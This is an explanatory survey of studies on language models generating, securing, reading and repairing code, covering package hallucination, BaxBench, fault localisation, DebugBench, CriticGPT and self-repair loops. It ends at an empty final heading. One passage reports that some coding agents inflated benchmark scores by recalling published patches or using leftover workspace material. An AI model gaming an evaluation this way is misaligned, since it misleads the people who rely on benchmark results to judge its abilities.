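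GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo could often spot the inventions afterwards. When Spracklen and colleagues asked whether a given name was a valid Python package, both models were right more than 75% of the time. To reduce inventions, the researchers had two small open models check their own package lists and try again. The rate of invented names fell from 16.1% to 13.0% for a DeepSeek model but barely changed for a Code Llama model, which labelled most names as valid. Further training on real package names cut the DeepSeek model's rate to 2.7%, but its HumanEval score fell from 51.4% to 25.3%.

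Newer measurements mostly concern small models. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that on average 24.7% of the Python packages recommended by eight models were invented, or 11.5% when the prompt included information retrieved from outside the model. Two of the eight have only about 1.5 billion parameters, so the average is weak evidence about leading models. The 24.7% rises to 32.3% if modules that come with Python are counted as invented because they aren't in the registry.

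*Importing Phantoms* (2025) proposes a stricter definition, which also counts a package as invented if it was first registered after the model's training cutoff. The model can't have learned the name from the package itself, so either the match is a coincidence or somebody has registered a name that a model invented.

GPT-4 Turbo invented packages less often than GPT-3.5, but that doesn't show how often the leading models of late 2026 do. Coding agents should at least remove many of the harmless cases, where nobody has registered the invented name, because an agent that runs the install command sees it fail and can try something else. If an attacker has registered the name, the command succeeds and falsely reassures the agent, as it would a person.

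### Code that an attacker can exploit

*BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of web applications, illustrates the problem with a calculator. The user sends a sum, and the program has to return the answer. In Python, one line is enough:

```python
return eval(s)
```

The function `eval` runs any text as Python code. Given `3 + 4 - 2`, it returns 5, so the program passes an ordinary test. But a visitor can also send a command unrelated to arithmetic, or a calculation so large that the server can't do anything else while working on it.

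Khoury, Avila and colleagues (2023), in *How Secure is Code Generated by ChatGPT?*, asked GPT-3.5 for 21 short programs, most of them in C++. They chose each task because it carried the risk of a particular security flaw. For example, a program that stores a user's text in a database may let a visitor insert database commands. They didn't ask for secure code, to imitate a beginner who wouldn't think of it. Only 5 of the 21 programs were secure against the relevant attack. After the researchers pointed out the problem and asked for a safer version, GPT-3.5 corrected 7 of the other 16.

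The paper describes how ChatGPT answered questions about 12 of the 16 insecure programs. It recognised the weakness in 11 of them, but in four cases only after the researchers had named the type of attack. It said that a program that unpacks zip files was secure, but when asked about two well-known attacks that use zip files, it acknowledged both and suggested suitable defences. The twelfth program joins two strings of text. ChatGPT advised the user to supply the correct lengths, which does not protect against someone who deliberately supplies wrong ones.

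ChatGPT recognised 11 weaknesses, but only five were gone from the version that Khoury and colleagues scored as its correction. When a file server let visitors read files outside the shared folder, ChatGPT explained the flaw well, but a novice attacker could get around the two checks it added. ChatGPT also raised a false alarm, much like the one about `resize` in the Java study, when it claimed that a program for removing backslashes was open to an attack that the program resisted.

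The sample was small, and the tasks were chosen to cause trouble, so 5 out of 21 isn't the success rate for ordinary requests. The count is lenient in one respect, because Khoury and colleagues judged each program only on the weakness they had in mind. They counted a password program as corrected once it stored passwords properly, although it still appeared open to the database attack. They didn't test GPT-4, which came out during the project.

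Larger tests now run real attacks against the generated code. *BaxBench* has 392 tasks, made up of 28 applications to be written in each of 14 frameworks. When it appeared in early 2025, attacks succeeded against about half of the programs that worked correctly, and the best model wrote correct and secure programs for 35% of the tasks. *AutoBaxBuilder* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, wrote working programs for 81% of the tasks and working, secure ones for 60%. Attacks therefore succeeded against about a quarter of its working programs, compared with about half for the earlier models.

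That improvement looks smaller on new tasks. Von Arx and colleagues had language models write 40 new applications with tests and attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 still produced working programs 83% of the time, but only 36% of its programs were both working and secure. The new attacks are more thorough. On the original BaxBench applications, they flagged more than twice as many programs as the expert-written attacks did. A program can withstand every attack tried and still be insecure, so the 60% was an upper limit.

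As with RobustAPI, it matters whether the model couldn't write safe code or hadn't been asked to. Farinha (2026), in *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 on the 28 BaxBench applications in one framework, using three prompts. The first described only the application. The second added general security requirements, which software selected from the task description. The third listed the weaknesses that the attacks would target.

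| Prompt | Working programs | Working, no successful attack | Share of working programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application only | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| With general requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| With the tested weaknesses | 27 | 23 | 85% |

The general requirements made the working programs safer, but fewer programs worked, so the number that were both working and secure rose only from 17 to 18. Some of the stricter programs failed because of the tests. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the functional test tried to register with `pass1`. Others rejected input that the attacks needed, which left their security partly untested. With 28 programs, none of these differences is statistically reliable, and Farinha wrote the security manual that supplied the requirements. Still, the pattern resembles the one from 2023, in that the model can avoid many weaknesses when the prompt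 mentions them but often fails to otherwise.

In April 2026, *Claude Opus 4.7 Sets New Records* (Haynes, 2026) reported that an agent using that model produced working code for 91.1% of the tasks in a benchmark run by the security company Endor Labs, but secure code for only 22.9%, up from 7.8% when the same agent used the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two months later, *Recall, Not Reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) found that some agents in a newer round had inflated their scores by reproducing published patches from memory or using material left in the workspace. After Endor Labs corrected for this, agents still produced secure code far less often than working code. Endor Labs sells security products, so it benefits from alarming results.

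Amplifying's *AI Security Decisions*, by contrast, found that agents with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 met about 84% of the most important security requirements. The two kinds of figure conflict less than they seem to, because one missed requirement can make a program insecure, just as one wrong method makes a whole ClassEval class fail.

Current models are much better than GPT-3.5 at security work when security is the task. On Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), which tests finding and patching security bugs, the top score on 5 November 2026 was 80%. Insecure code has also become less common on BaxBench, the test with the longest record. But programmers who don't mention security still can't count on getting secure code.

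### Running speed

Most unit tests also miss slow code unless it hits a time limit. For example, two programs might both correctly find a duplicate in a list of 100,000 numbers. One compares every pair, which may take 5 billion comparisons. The other keeps a set of the numbers it has already seen, which takes at most 100,000 look-ups.

In *Evaluating the Performance of LLM-Generated Code for ChatGPT-4 and AutoGen*, Elnashar, Moundas and colleagues compared GPT-4's Python code with highly rated Stack Overflow answers to seven questions about arrays. They tried several wordings of each question, some of which asked for fast code, and collected 100 answers per wording. They timed the programs on arrays of 1,000 to 100,000 items. The human answer was the fastest only for finding a duplicate number, and it was the slowest for finding a missing number. GPT-4 also generally beat GPT-3.5 Turbo.

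The comparison favoured GPT-4, because each human answer competed with up to 600 of its answers. If all the answers had been equally good, the human one would have come first about once in 600 problems, so one win in seven is quite respectable. Stack Overflow users also vote for answers that are clear or arrived early, so a top-rated answer may not be the fastest code that people can write. Elnashar and colleagues show that GPT-4 could produce fast code for these problems, but a programmer would have had to generate and time hundreds of versions to find it.

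## Finding and fixing a bug from one prompt

To debug code, a programmer reads it, works out what it does with a given input, finds the line that causes the failure, explains the cause, changes the code and checks that nothing else has broken. When a user pasted a faulty function into ChatGPT and asked for a fix, the model had to do all of this in one reply, without running the program. In the Java study, both models repaired two short programs this way but also reported a fault that didn't exist. Larger studies have tested these steps separately.

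### Working out what the code does

*Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (Lehtinen, Koutcheme and Hellas, 2024) tested how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could read code. GPT-3.5 wrote ten different solutions to each of six beginners' Python exercises. Software then generated 399 multiple-choice questions about these 60 programs, and both models answered them.

| Question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
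| Which of these are parameter names? | 95% | 100% |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 88% | 100% |
| What role does this variable play? | 83% | 91% |
| Which of these are variable names? | 73% | 98% |
| How many times does this loop run? | 68% | 86% |
| On which line does the program create this variable? | 63% | 93% |
| Which values does this variable take, in order? | 55% | 70% |
| Which is the last line of this loop? | 40% | 72% |
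| All questions | 69% | 88% |

GPT-4 did better on every type of question, but the last two types remained hard for both models. One question about the end of a loop concerned a program that begins like this (with shorter names here):

```python
def average(numbers):
    total = 0
    count = 0
    for num in numbers:
        if num > 0:
            total += num
            count += 1
```

GPT-4 was asked about a loop that starts on line 4 and ends on line 7, and it answered that the loop ended on line 6. Its explanation listed line 7 as part of the loop but still concluded that the loop ended on line 6. Lehtinen and colleagues found this pattern of a wrong choice followed by a faulty explanation supporting it in 14 of GPT-4's 47 incorrect answers. The prompt asked for an answer and an explanation, and GPT-4 nearly always gave the answer first. Since a model can't erase tokens, the explanation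 came too late to change the answer. A small informal trial suggested that discussing each option before choosing would reduce such errors.

Miscounted lines caused another 13 of GPT-4's errors and 30 of GPT-3.5's. These are less serious than mistakes in tracing values, because a programmer can usually see which line the model means. Even so, both models probably traced programs better than the average beginner, since students in earlier research correctly answered only 30% to 50% of similar questions about their own code.

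Savelka, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Thrilled by Your Progress!*, gave GPT-4 110 questions that asked it to choose the correct output of short Python programs from three courses. It got 86 right (78%). An older text-completion model from the GPT-3.5 family, not the one behind ChatGPT, got 53 right (48%).

Some of GPT-4's errors matter for debugging. In one program, the last line, which would have printed the result, was commented out, so Python would ignore it. GPT-4 answered as if the line would run. Savelka and colleagues examined 67 questions about code that GPT-4 had got wrong. In 13 of them, the code didn't match its apparent purpose, and GPT-4 sometimes answered according to the purpose. This is a handicap in debugging because a bug is a difference between what the code is meant to do and what it does.

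GPT-4 also made mistakes when it had to combine steps it could explain separately. Suppose a program takes the text "hot and cold", replaces "hot" with "cold", and then replaces "cold" with "hot". The first replacement gives "cold and cold", and the second gives "hot and hot". On a question of this kind, GPT-4 answered that the second replacement restored the original text. When asked about that replacement alone, it correctly explained that Python changes every match.

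### Finding the faulty line

The next step is fault localisation, which means identifying the line or function that causes a failure. In *Large Language Models in Fault Localisation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2023) tested this on 280 faulty functions from six projects in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from open-source Java projects, with tests that expose them. The models received one function at a time and listed up to five suspicious lines, most suspicious first.

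The usual measure is top-n, the number of functions for which a faulty line appears among the first n lines on the list. A function whose faulty line comes third counts towards top-5 but not top-1. The table gives top-1 and top-5 as shares of the 280 functions, with the models' figures averaged over five runs.

| Method | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, function only | 29% | 57% |
| GPT-3.5, with a failed test and its error message | 31% | 60% |
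| GPT-4, function only | 34% | 63% |
| GPT-4, with a failed test and its error message | 50% | 75% |
| Ochiai, a statistical method | 26% | 66% |

Ochiai doesn't analyse the meaning of the code at all. It records which lines each test runs and gives every line a score:

suspicion = f / √(F × (f + p))

Here f is the number of failing tests that run the line, p is the number of passing tests that run it, and F is the total number of failing tests. Suppose two tests fail and both run lines A and B. If two passing tests also run A and 16 also run B, A scores 2 / √(2 × 4) = 0.71 and B scores 2 / √(2 × 18) = 0.33, so A is more suspicious. This simple formula put a faulty line in the top five more often than GPT-4 did from the function's code alone, but Ochiai needs a set of tests, at least one of which fails.

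The error message helped GPT-4 far more than the test did. Its top-1 score was 49% with the message but no test, and 37% with the test but no message, which was barely better than with the function alone.

GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 may be somewhat exaggerated, because Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4 through ChatGPT's web page and GPT-3.5 through the developer interface. They chose the web page for GPT-4 because it did better there. In a trial on one project with 21 faulty functions, GPT-4 named a faulty line first for 12.4 functions on average through the web page, but only 8 through the developer interface. GPT-3.5 did about equally well in both.

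#### From a function to a class

Giving the model the function that contains the bug removes most of the search, since the projects average between 6,700 and 64,500 lines. So Wu and colleagues also gave GPT-4 whole classes, though they could use only 56 because the others were too long for the prompt. Even with the test and error message, GPT-4 named a faulty line first in 16% of the classes and in its top five in 31%. When they instead gave it only the faulty line and up to five lines on either side, it named a faulty line first 64% of the time. The faulty line was usually in the middle of that excerpt, which partly gave away the answer. They didn't test GPT-3.5 on whole classes.

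In their summary, Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4's top-1 score was 47% higher on functions and 50% lower on classes than that of SmartFL, a method that combines test runs with an analysis of the program. However, the two methods' averages cover different projects, because there were no SmartFL results for some of them. On the projects that both methods covered, GPT-4 still did better on functions and worse on classes, but the gaps were smaller, at 40% and 38%.

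GPT-4 also had trouble locating bugs caused by missing code, which are hard to pin to a line because every existing line is correct. Wu and colleagues looked at 12 bugs that SmartFL located and GPT-4 didn't, and seven of them were of this kind.

Defects4J has been public since 2014, so its bugs and their fixes may have been in GPT-4's training data. To check whether this affected the results, Wu and colleagues collected 77 faulty student programs written in 2022 or later. Given only the code, GPT-4 ranked the faulty line first in 34% of them, the same share as on Defects4J. This result is only partly reassuring because the student programs should have been easier, averaging 26 lines and each needing a change to just one line. If they were easier, the equal scores could mean that memorization helped GPT-4 on Defects4J.

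*Large Language Models for Fault Localization* (Li, Jie and Yang, 2025) tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 mini, on Defects4J. Adding the bug report improved the results, but worked examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning didn't help consistently.

### Fixing textbook bugs

QuixBugs is a set of 40 classic algorithms, such as sorting a list or finding the shortest path, each with a small bug that usually takes a one-line change to fix. It has the same 40 bugs in Python and in Java. This is one of them:

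```python
def bitcount(n):
    count = 0
    while n:
        n ^= n - 1
        count += 1
    return count
```

The function should count the 1s in a number's binary form. For 6, which is 110 in binary, it should return 2. The bug is the operator `^`, which should be `&`. With `&`, each pass removes the rightmost 1, so 110 becomes 100 and then 000, and the loop stops after two passes. With `^`, 110 becomes 011, then 001, and then stays at 001, so the loop never ends.

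In *An Analysis of the Automatic Bug Fixing Performance of ChatGPT* (2023), Sobania, Hanna and colleagues gave the 40 Python programs to ChatGPT in December 2022 and January 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. They removed the comments and asked, "Does this program have a bug? How to fix it?" ChatGPT fixed 19 of the programs at least once in four attempts, but only two of them every time. It failed on `bitcount` in all four attempts. Overall, it succeeded in 32 of the 160 attempts, or 20%, which is closer to what a user who asked once would have experienced.

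ChatGPT's most common reply was a request for more information, which was reasonable because the prompt left out what the program should do and how it failed. When Sobania and colleagues gave ChatGPT one hint, such as an input and the expected output, the number of fixed programs rose to 31.

If ChatGPT wrote a complete new program without identifying the bug, they didn't count it as a fix, even if the program worked, because they assumed ChatGPT was reproducing an algorithm from its training data.

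*Exploring the Limits of ChatGPT in Software Security Applications* (2023) used QuixBugs with a more lenient rule, under which a fix counted if it passed all the tests:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 24 of 40 | 33 of 40 |
| Java | 14 of 40 | 34 of 40 |

GPT-4 did well in both languages. GPT-3.5 did much worse in Java, although the bugs were the same. This may be partly because it added an extra `main` function, the starting point of a Java program, when asked for a fix. If that interfered with the tests, the score may understate the quality of some of its repairs.

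### Fixing planted bugs

QuixBugs is small and has been public since 2017. Tian, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *DebugBench*, wanted far more bugs that the models couldn't have seen. They collected correct solutions to LeetCode problems, all of them posted after the models' 2021 training cutoff, and used GPT-4 to spoil them:

1. They gave GPT-4 a correct program and a type of bug, and asked it to add such a bug without leaving a comment about it.
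2. Software ran the new program and rejected it if it still passed all the tests.
3. To make programs with two, three or four bugs, the researchers merged versions of a program that had one bug each.
4. Three programmers inspected 180 of the results and found 92% of them satisfactory.

The benchmark has 4,253 faulty programs in C++, Java and Python. Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and GPT-4-0613, giving each model one attempt per program. Three programmers also tried 72 bugs each. The table combines the results for the 18 bug types into four groups.

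| Bug | Example | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Programmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | A missing colon | 77% | 88% | 98% |
| Reference | A call to a method that doesn't exist | 70% | 80% | 92% |
| Logic | A wrong condition in an `if` statement | 55% | 70% | 81% |
| Several at once | Two to four of the above | 47% | 62% | 78% |

Tian and colleagues report overall pass rates of 62.1% for GPT-3.5 and 75.0% for GPT-4. These figures appear to be simple averages of the rates for the four groups, although more than half of the programs have several bugs. If every program counts equally, the rates are about 57% and 71%.

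The programmers took about 20 minutes per bug and could run the code, while the models took less than ten seconds without running anything. Small differences between the programmers and GPT-4 aren't reliable because there were only 12 human attempts for each type of bug.

The logic bugs are probably the best guide to GPT-4's usefulness, because few people would need a chatbot to find a missing colon that a compiler already reports. The models failed on surprisingly many syntax errors, given that the rest of the program was correct. They must have missed the error, broken something else or returned the code in a form that the software couldn't use.

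Tian and colleagues also had the two models write solutions to the same problems from scratch. Fixing a syntax or reference error was generally easier than writing a solution, but fixing a logic error could be just as hard. The models were somewhat more likely to fix a program if they could also solve the problem from scratch (correlations of 0.12 to 0.35).

### Correcting student programs

*Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo on 514 exam answers from first-year students in Barcelona. The students had written Python functions for five problems, two about strings and three about lists. The models had to decide whether each program was correct and, if they judged it faulty, list its problems and write a corrected version. The table adds up their decisions for all five problems.

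| | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs judged faulty | 74% | 91% |
| Correct programs judged faulty | 46% | 37% |
| Corrected versions that passed the tests, string problems | 73% and 75% | 97% and 94% |
| Corrected versions that passed the tests, list problems | 93% to 97% | Over 98% |

On the string problems, about a quarter of GPT-3.5 Turbo's corrected programs still failed the tests. Its much better results on the list problems are misleading, because it judged most of those programs faulty and about half of the ones it "corrected" were already correct, compared with about a sixth on the string problems. These programs would pass the tests as long as GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't break them.

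The prompt made the task easier too. It included the tests and three sample programs for the same problem, with model feedback. The feedback for a faulty sample contained a corrected version, so the models may well have had a working solution to copy. The models' corrected programs differed a lot from the students' own. On most problems, the number of characters changed was about half the length of the student's program, and on one it was more than 70%. Under the rules that Sobania and colleagues applied to QuixBugs, some of these would probably have counted as new programs rather than fixes.

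A student also needs a correct explanation of the bug, which was harder for the models to give. On one string problem, GPT-3.5 Turbo named at least one real fault in only 37% of the faulty programs, compared with 88% for GPT-4 Turbo. But between 20% and 42% of GPT-4 Turbo's comments on faulty programs, depending on the problem, included a fault that didn't exist.

Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez showed 11 students four examples of GPT-4 Turbo's feedback. In the two examples where the feedback was wrong, the students believed it in 9 of 19 responses. Many of those who judged the feedback correctly had run the code to check it. Others trusted it because it seemed perfect.

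### Reviewing code with CriticGPT

Every program in QuixBugs and DebugBench has a bug, but someone reviewing code doesn't know whether there is one, so false alarms matter more in code review. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to comment on code written by ChatGPT.

To create training examples, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. OpenAI asked them to check that an existing model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI trained CriticGPT to write critiques that would get high ratings.

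In one example, GPT-4 had to restrict a function to opening files in the folder `/safedir`, and its code checked whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that this was insecure. The path `/safedir2/secret.txt` also begins that way. CriticGPT also warned about symbolic links, which are files that point to another location. Its suggested replacement would block `/safedir2` but not a symbolic link inside the permitted folder. It exaggerated other problems in the function, for example by warning that opening files in read-only mode might create vulnerabilities.

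McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on inserted bugs and on natural bugs, which ChatGPT had produced itself and a human rater had noticed. On inserted bugs, people preferred the model's critiques to those of human reviewers more than 80% of the time, and the model caught many more bugs. On natural bugs, people preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63% of the time. The human reviewers typically had five years of Python experience, could run the code and spent about 50 minutes on each review, but some didn't know the libraries involved.

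CriticGPT invented bugs and complained about trivial matters much more often than the human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT. McAleese and colleagues call the rate "still quite high". They could reduce it, but only by accepting that the model would miss more real bugs. For each program, their software generated 28 critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

r + λh

where r is a second model's estimate of the critique's quality, h is the number of passages it comments on, and λ is a number that the researchers set. A higher λ favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also contain more false alarms.

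Human reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments could delete the bad ones. They wrote more complete reviews than people working alone and reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reports that people with this help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This means that raters preferred the assisted review in 60% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no difference.

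The critics were much less useful for difficult contest problems. People saw two solutions, one of which passed the tests, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running the code. An early version of the critic didn't help them significantly.

### Planted, textbook and real bugs

Each source of bugs has its own bias. With textbook bugs like those in QuixBugs, a model may know the correct algorithm so well that it can rewrite the function without finding the fault. Planted bugs can be new, but they are small changes to otherwise correct programs, so a model can sometimes fix one by changing the code back to its most common form, without working out what the program does.

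Tian and colleagues tried to show that DebugBench's planted bugs were realistic by giving GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet pairs of bugs, one from DebugBench and one from QuixBugs, and asking which was more likely to occur in practice. GPT-4 chose the DebugBench bug 57% of the time and Claude 53%. This is weak evidence because GPT-4 had created the DebugBench bugs and QuixBugs is a poor stand-in for bugs in large projects.

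McAleese and colleagues, however, found that the bugs they inserted were more serious than the natural ones and harder for people to catch. This is partly because a person had already noticed each natural bug in their test, so the sample left out bugs that everyone overlooks.

Defects4J contains bugs from real projects, but they are old and public, and researchers usually have to shorten the programs to fit the prompt. Recent student programs avoid both problems, but they are short and contain beginners' mistakes. No single score from these tests measures debugging ability in general.

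### When a fix passes the tests but is wrong

Most repair studies count a fix as correct if the program passes its tests, which can be misleading. Sobania and colleagues cite results from ten older repair tools, which search for changes that make the tests pass. Together, the tools produced passing versions of 16 QuixBugs programs, but only seven of the 16 were correct.

Suppose a function should return a number without its minus sign, and the tests check only that 3 gives 3 and −2 gives 2. This line passes both:

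```python
return 2 if x < 0 else x
```

This fix is wrong for every negative number except −2. A tool that uses only test results can't distinguish it from a proper fix. A language model is less likely to produce such odd code, because people rarely write it, but a plausible fix can also fail on untested inputs. DebugBench reduces this risk by using between 9 and 103 tests per program, most of them hidden.

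Tests can also miss new bugs. Both models in the Java study rewrote the working `resize` method so that arrays could no longer be made shorter, and a test that only made arrays longer wouldn't have caught this. In four of the QuixBugs categories Sobania and colleagues describe, ChatGPT's reply contained no correct fix, and in another it fixed the original bug but introduced a new one. A programmer therefore needs to run the old tests, add one for the reported bug and read the changes.

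Newer models are far better at fixing bugs, but most current results come from tests with more than one prompt. The leading models have nearly solved SWE-bench, where a model can usually search the project, run its code and revise a fix that fails. Scores from such tests don't show how often the same model would succeed in a single reply.

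## Repairing code over several attempts

When a programmer's first fix fails, the usual response is to run the code, look at the error and try again. Self-repair puts a model through the same routine. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, divide it into four steps:

1. The model writes a program from a description of the task.
2. Software runs the program against unit tests and stops if it passes.
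3. If it fails, the software returns an error message or a failed test, and a model or a person explains what went wrong.
4. The model receives the task, the faulty program and this feedback, and writes a new version.

Many systems skip the explanation, and many repeat steps 2 to 4 several times.

*Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the task is to list the customers in an orders database who have both an order marked "On Road" and an order marked "Shipped". The first query selects orders with either status, so it also returns customers who have only one of the two. The second selects orders with both statuses and returns nothing, because an order can't have two statuses. The third query is correct. It searches for each status separately and keeps the names that appear in both lists.

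### Four kinds of feedback

- **A bare verdict.** The model learns only that the program is wrong.
- **An error message or failed test.** This shows where the program crashed, or which input gave the wrong output.
- **The model's own explanation.** The model describes its code line by line and compares the description with the task. Programmers call this rubber duck debugging, after the habit of explaining code to a toy duck.
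- **A person's explanation.** Someone reads the program and describes the fault.

Chen, Lin and colleagues compared the first three. The models translated 560 functions from C++ to Python and solved 500 problems from MBPP, the set of short Python tasks. They had up to ten rounds of debugging, but most successful repairs took three or fewer.

| Feedback | Translation, GPT-3.5 | Translation, GPT-4 | MBPP, GPT-3.5 | MBPP, GPT-4 |
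|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 89.1% | 77.3% | 67.6% | 72.8% |
| Verdict only | 91.6% | 80.9% | 70.8% | 78.8% |
| Test results | 92.7% | 88.8% | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| Test results and own explanation | 92.7% | 90.4% | 74.2% | 80.4% |
| Own explanation, without running the tests | 89.1% | 78.0% | 68.2% | 76.0% |

On MBPP, telling GPT-4 only whether its code was correct produced most of the improvement it got from seeing the test results. On code translation, the details of those results mattered far more. Many translation errors come from differences between the languages, which are easy to overlook until the code runs. For example, integer division of −7 by 2 gives −3 in C++ but −4 in Python.

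When the models had to judge their own code (last row), GPT-3.5's translation score didn't change. Chen, Lin and colleagues found that both models tended to be overconfident about their first answers. Self-repair also did little for database queries, where there were no tests. When the models used their own explanations, GPT-3.5's score rose from 71.1% to 72.2% and GPT-4's from 73.2% to 73.6%.

Oddly, GPT-4 started 12 points behind GPT-3.5 on translation, so it had more to repair. Given test results and explanations, it fixed 58% of its failures, while GPT-3.5 fixed 33% of its own.

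### What a repair costs

Each repair gives the model another attempt at the problem, and a new program written from scratch might have worked just as well. A fair evaluation therefore compares a repair loop with the same number of programs written from scratch, using the same tests to pick out a correct one.

Suppose a model solves a certain problem in 30% of fresh attempts and repairs its failed programs 20% of the time. One attempt followed by one repair succeeds 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 44% of the time, which is 14 points better than a single attempt. Two fresh attempts succeed 1 − 0.70² = 51% of the time. Repair is the better use of a second attempt only if it succeeds more often than a fresh attempt at the same problem.

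Average scores can't show whether repairing failed code works better than making a fresh attempt. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model solves half the problems in a benchmark 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, for an average of 50%. Most of its failures are on the hard problems, so after a failure, the next fresh attempt succeeds only 18% of the time. A repair rate of 20% would be slightly better than that, despite being far below the model's average.

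Olausson and colleagues made this comparison with early snapshots of both models, using HumanEval and 300 problems from APPS, a collection that ranges from beginners' exercises to competition problems. The models wrote up to 25 programs per problem and tried up to ten times to repair each one that failed. The researchers compared the result with pass@k for the same total number of programs.

Whether repair helped GPT-4 on APPS depended on how its attempts were divided between new programs and repairs. With ten initial programs and one repair of each, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as with 20 fresh programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, it solved 0.97 times as many as with 22 fresh programs. If both initial programs use the wrong method, ten repairs of each are unlikely to help, but ten different programs probably include one that is nearly right.

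Repairing code raised GPT-4's score on APPS by at most 8% compared with generating fresh programs. GPT-3.5 gained up to 34% on the competition problems in APPS, but on APPS as a whole it gained only marginally, and only with many initial programs. On HumanEval, where its score was already close to the maximum, it gained at most 3%. These percentages are relative to the score without repair.

Explanations also take tokens to write, so Olausson and colleagues repeated the analysis, measuring the budget in tokens, and found the same trends. When they simulated a chat user who debugs one program at a time before starting over, self-repair looked somewhat less useful.

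Repairing an answer has an advantage over generating several fresh ones when there are no tests to choose among them. On the database queries, Chen, Lin and colleagues found that Codex, an older OpenAI model, did as well with one self-debugged query as with 16 fresh ones. With no tests, the software chose among the 16 by taking the most common result.

### Diagnosis as the weak step

To find out which step limited the models' performance, Olausson and colleagues had GPT-4 explain the faults in GPT-3.5's programs, while GPT-3.5 still wrote the repairs. The table shows how many repairs passed the APPS tests.

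| Programs and repairs | Explanations | Introductory | Interview | Competition | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 | 13.7% | 4.2% | 1.5% | 4.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | 29.1% | 11.2% | 3.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 28.8% | 8.7% | 8.6% | 10.8% |

Better explanations more than doubled GPT-3.5's success rate, so it could often correct a program when given a good description of the fault. With this help, repairing programs also worked better than writing the same number from scratch. The last two rows are harder to compare because GPT-4 was repairing its own programs, which may have had different faults. On competition problems, GPT-3.5 still did worse than GPT-4, even with a good explanation.

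GPT-4's own diagnoses were often wrong. One of its programs had to name the election candidate with more votes than anyone else, but it required the winner to have more than half of all votes. It failed a test in which the winner had 4 of 11 votes. GPT-4 said the program should also accept exactly half, but with that change it would still have failed the test.

Olausson and colleagues then asked 16 people, 15 of them graduate students, to explain the faults in 40 of GPT-4's failed programs. GPT-4 wrote 25 repairs for each explanation. The share of repairs that passed rose from 33.3% with GPT-4's own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On the interview problems, it rose from 19.3% to 45.7%. The researchers judged 32 of GPT-4's 80 explanations to be obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 of the 80 human ones. People expressed uncertainty in seven explanations and GPT-4 in none.

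For each program, the participants had some help from the error message and two of GPT-4's explanations. Their own explanations sometimes went beyond diagnosis, for example by recommending a different algorithm, which supplies part of the solution. The experiment therefore doesn't separate finding the fault from knowing how to solve the problem. The quality of the participants' explanations also varied widely. For one program, all 25 repairs passed with one participant's explanation and none passed with the other's.

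### ChatRepair

Olausson and colleagues worked with short puzzles, while Xia and Zhang (2023), in *Keep the Conversation Going*, applied a repair loop to real Java bugs from the Defects4J collection. Their system, ChatRepair, used GPT-3.5 and fixed 162 of 337 bugs for $0.42 each.

ChatRepair's first prompt contains the faulty function, usually with the faulty lines blanked out, and details of one failed test: its name, the line where it failed and the error message. If the model's patch (its proposed change) fails, ChatRepair adds the patch and the new result to the conversation and asks again. After three attempts, it discards the conversation and returns to the first prompt, which limits the cost and gives the model a fresh start.

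In one case, the first patch referred to a type that didn't exist, so the program didn't compile. The second compiled but failed the original test. The third called an existing method and passed.

After a patch passes the tests, ChatRepair shows the model the patches that have passed so far and asks for alternatives, because a passing patch can still be wrong. One bug needed a condition that accepted both constructors and interfaces, two kinds of type in the program. The first patch accepted only constructors, but it passed because no test covered interfaces. A later alternative accepted both. Xia and Zhang checked by hand which patches were correct.

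GPT-3.5 fixed 105 of the bugs when it had neither the test details nor the conversation. The difference of 57 isn't all due to learning from failed patches. On 80 bugs that needed a change to one line, Xia and Zhang tried removing parts of the system:

| Version of ChatRepair | Bugs with a patch that passed |
|---|---|
| Full system | 64 |
| Bare verdict after each failed patch | 58 |
| No test details in the first prompt | 55 |

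The details of the original failure mattered at least as much as the later feedback, and the model could have received those details in a single prompt.

The price of $0.42 covered about 210,000 tokens at the time, but not the work of a programmer who has to choose the correct patch from those that pass the tests. ChatRepair also received the exact location of each bug, so it didn't have to locate bugs itself, which had been difficult for GPT-4. The bugs were also public, so the model may have seen their fixes in training. Of the correct patches, 36% were identical to the developers' own, though short fixes can match by coincidence.

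### How a loop goes wrong

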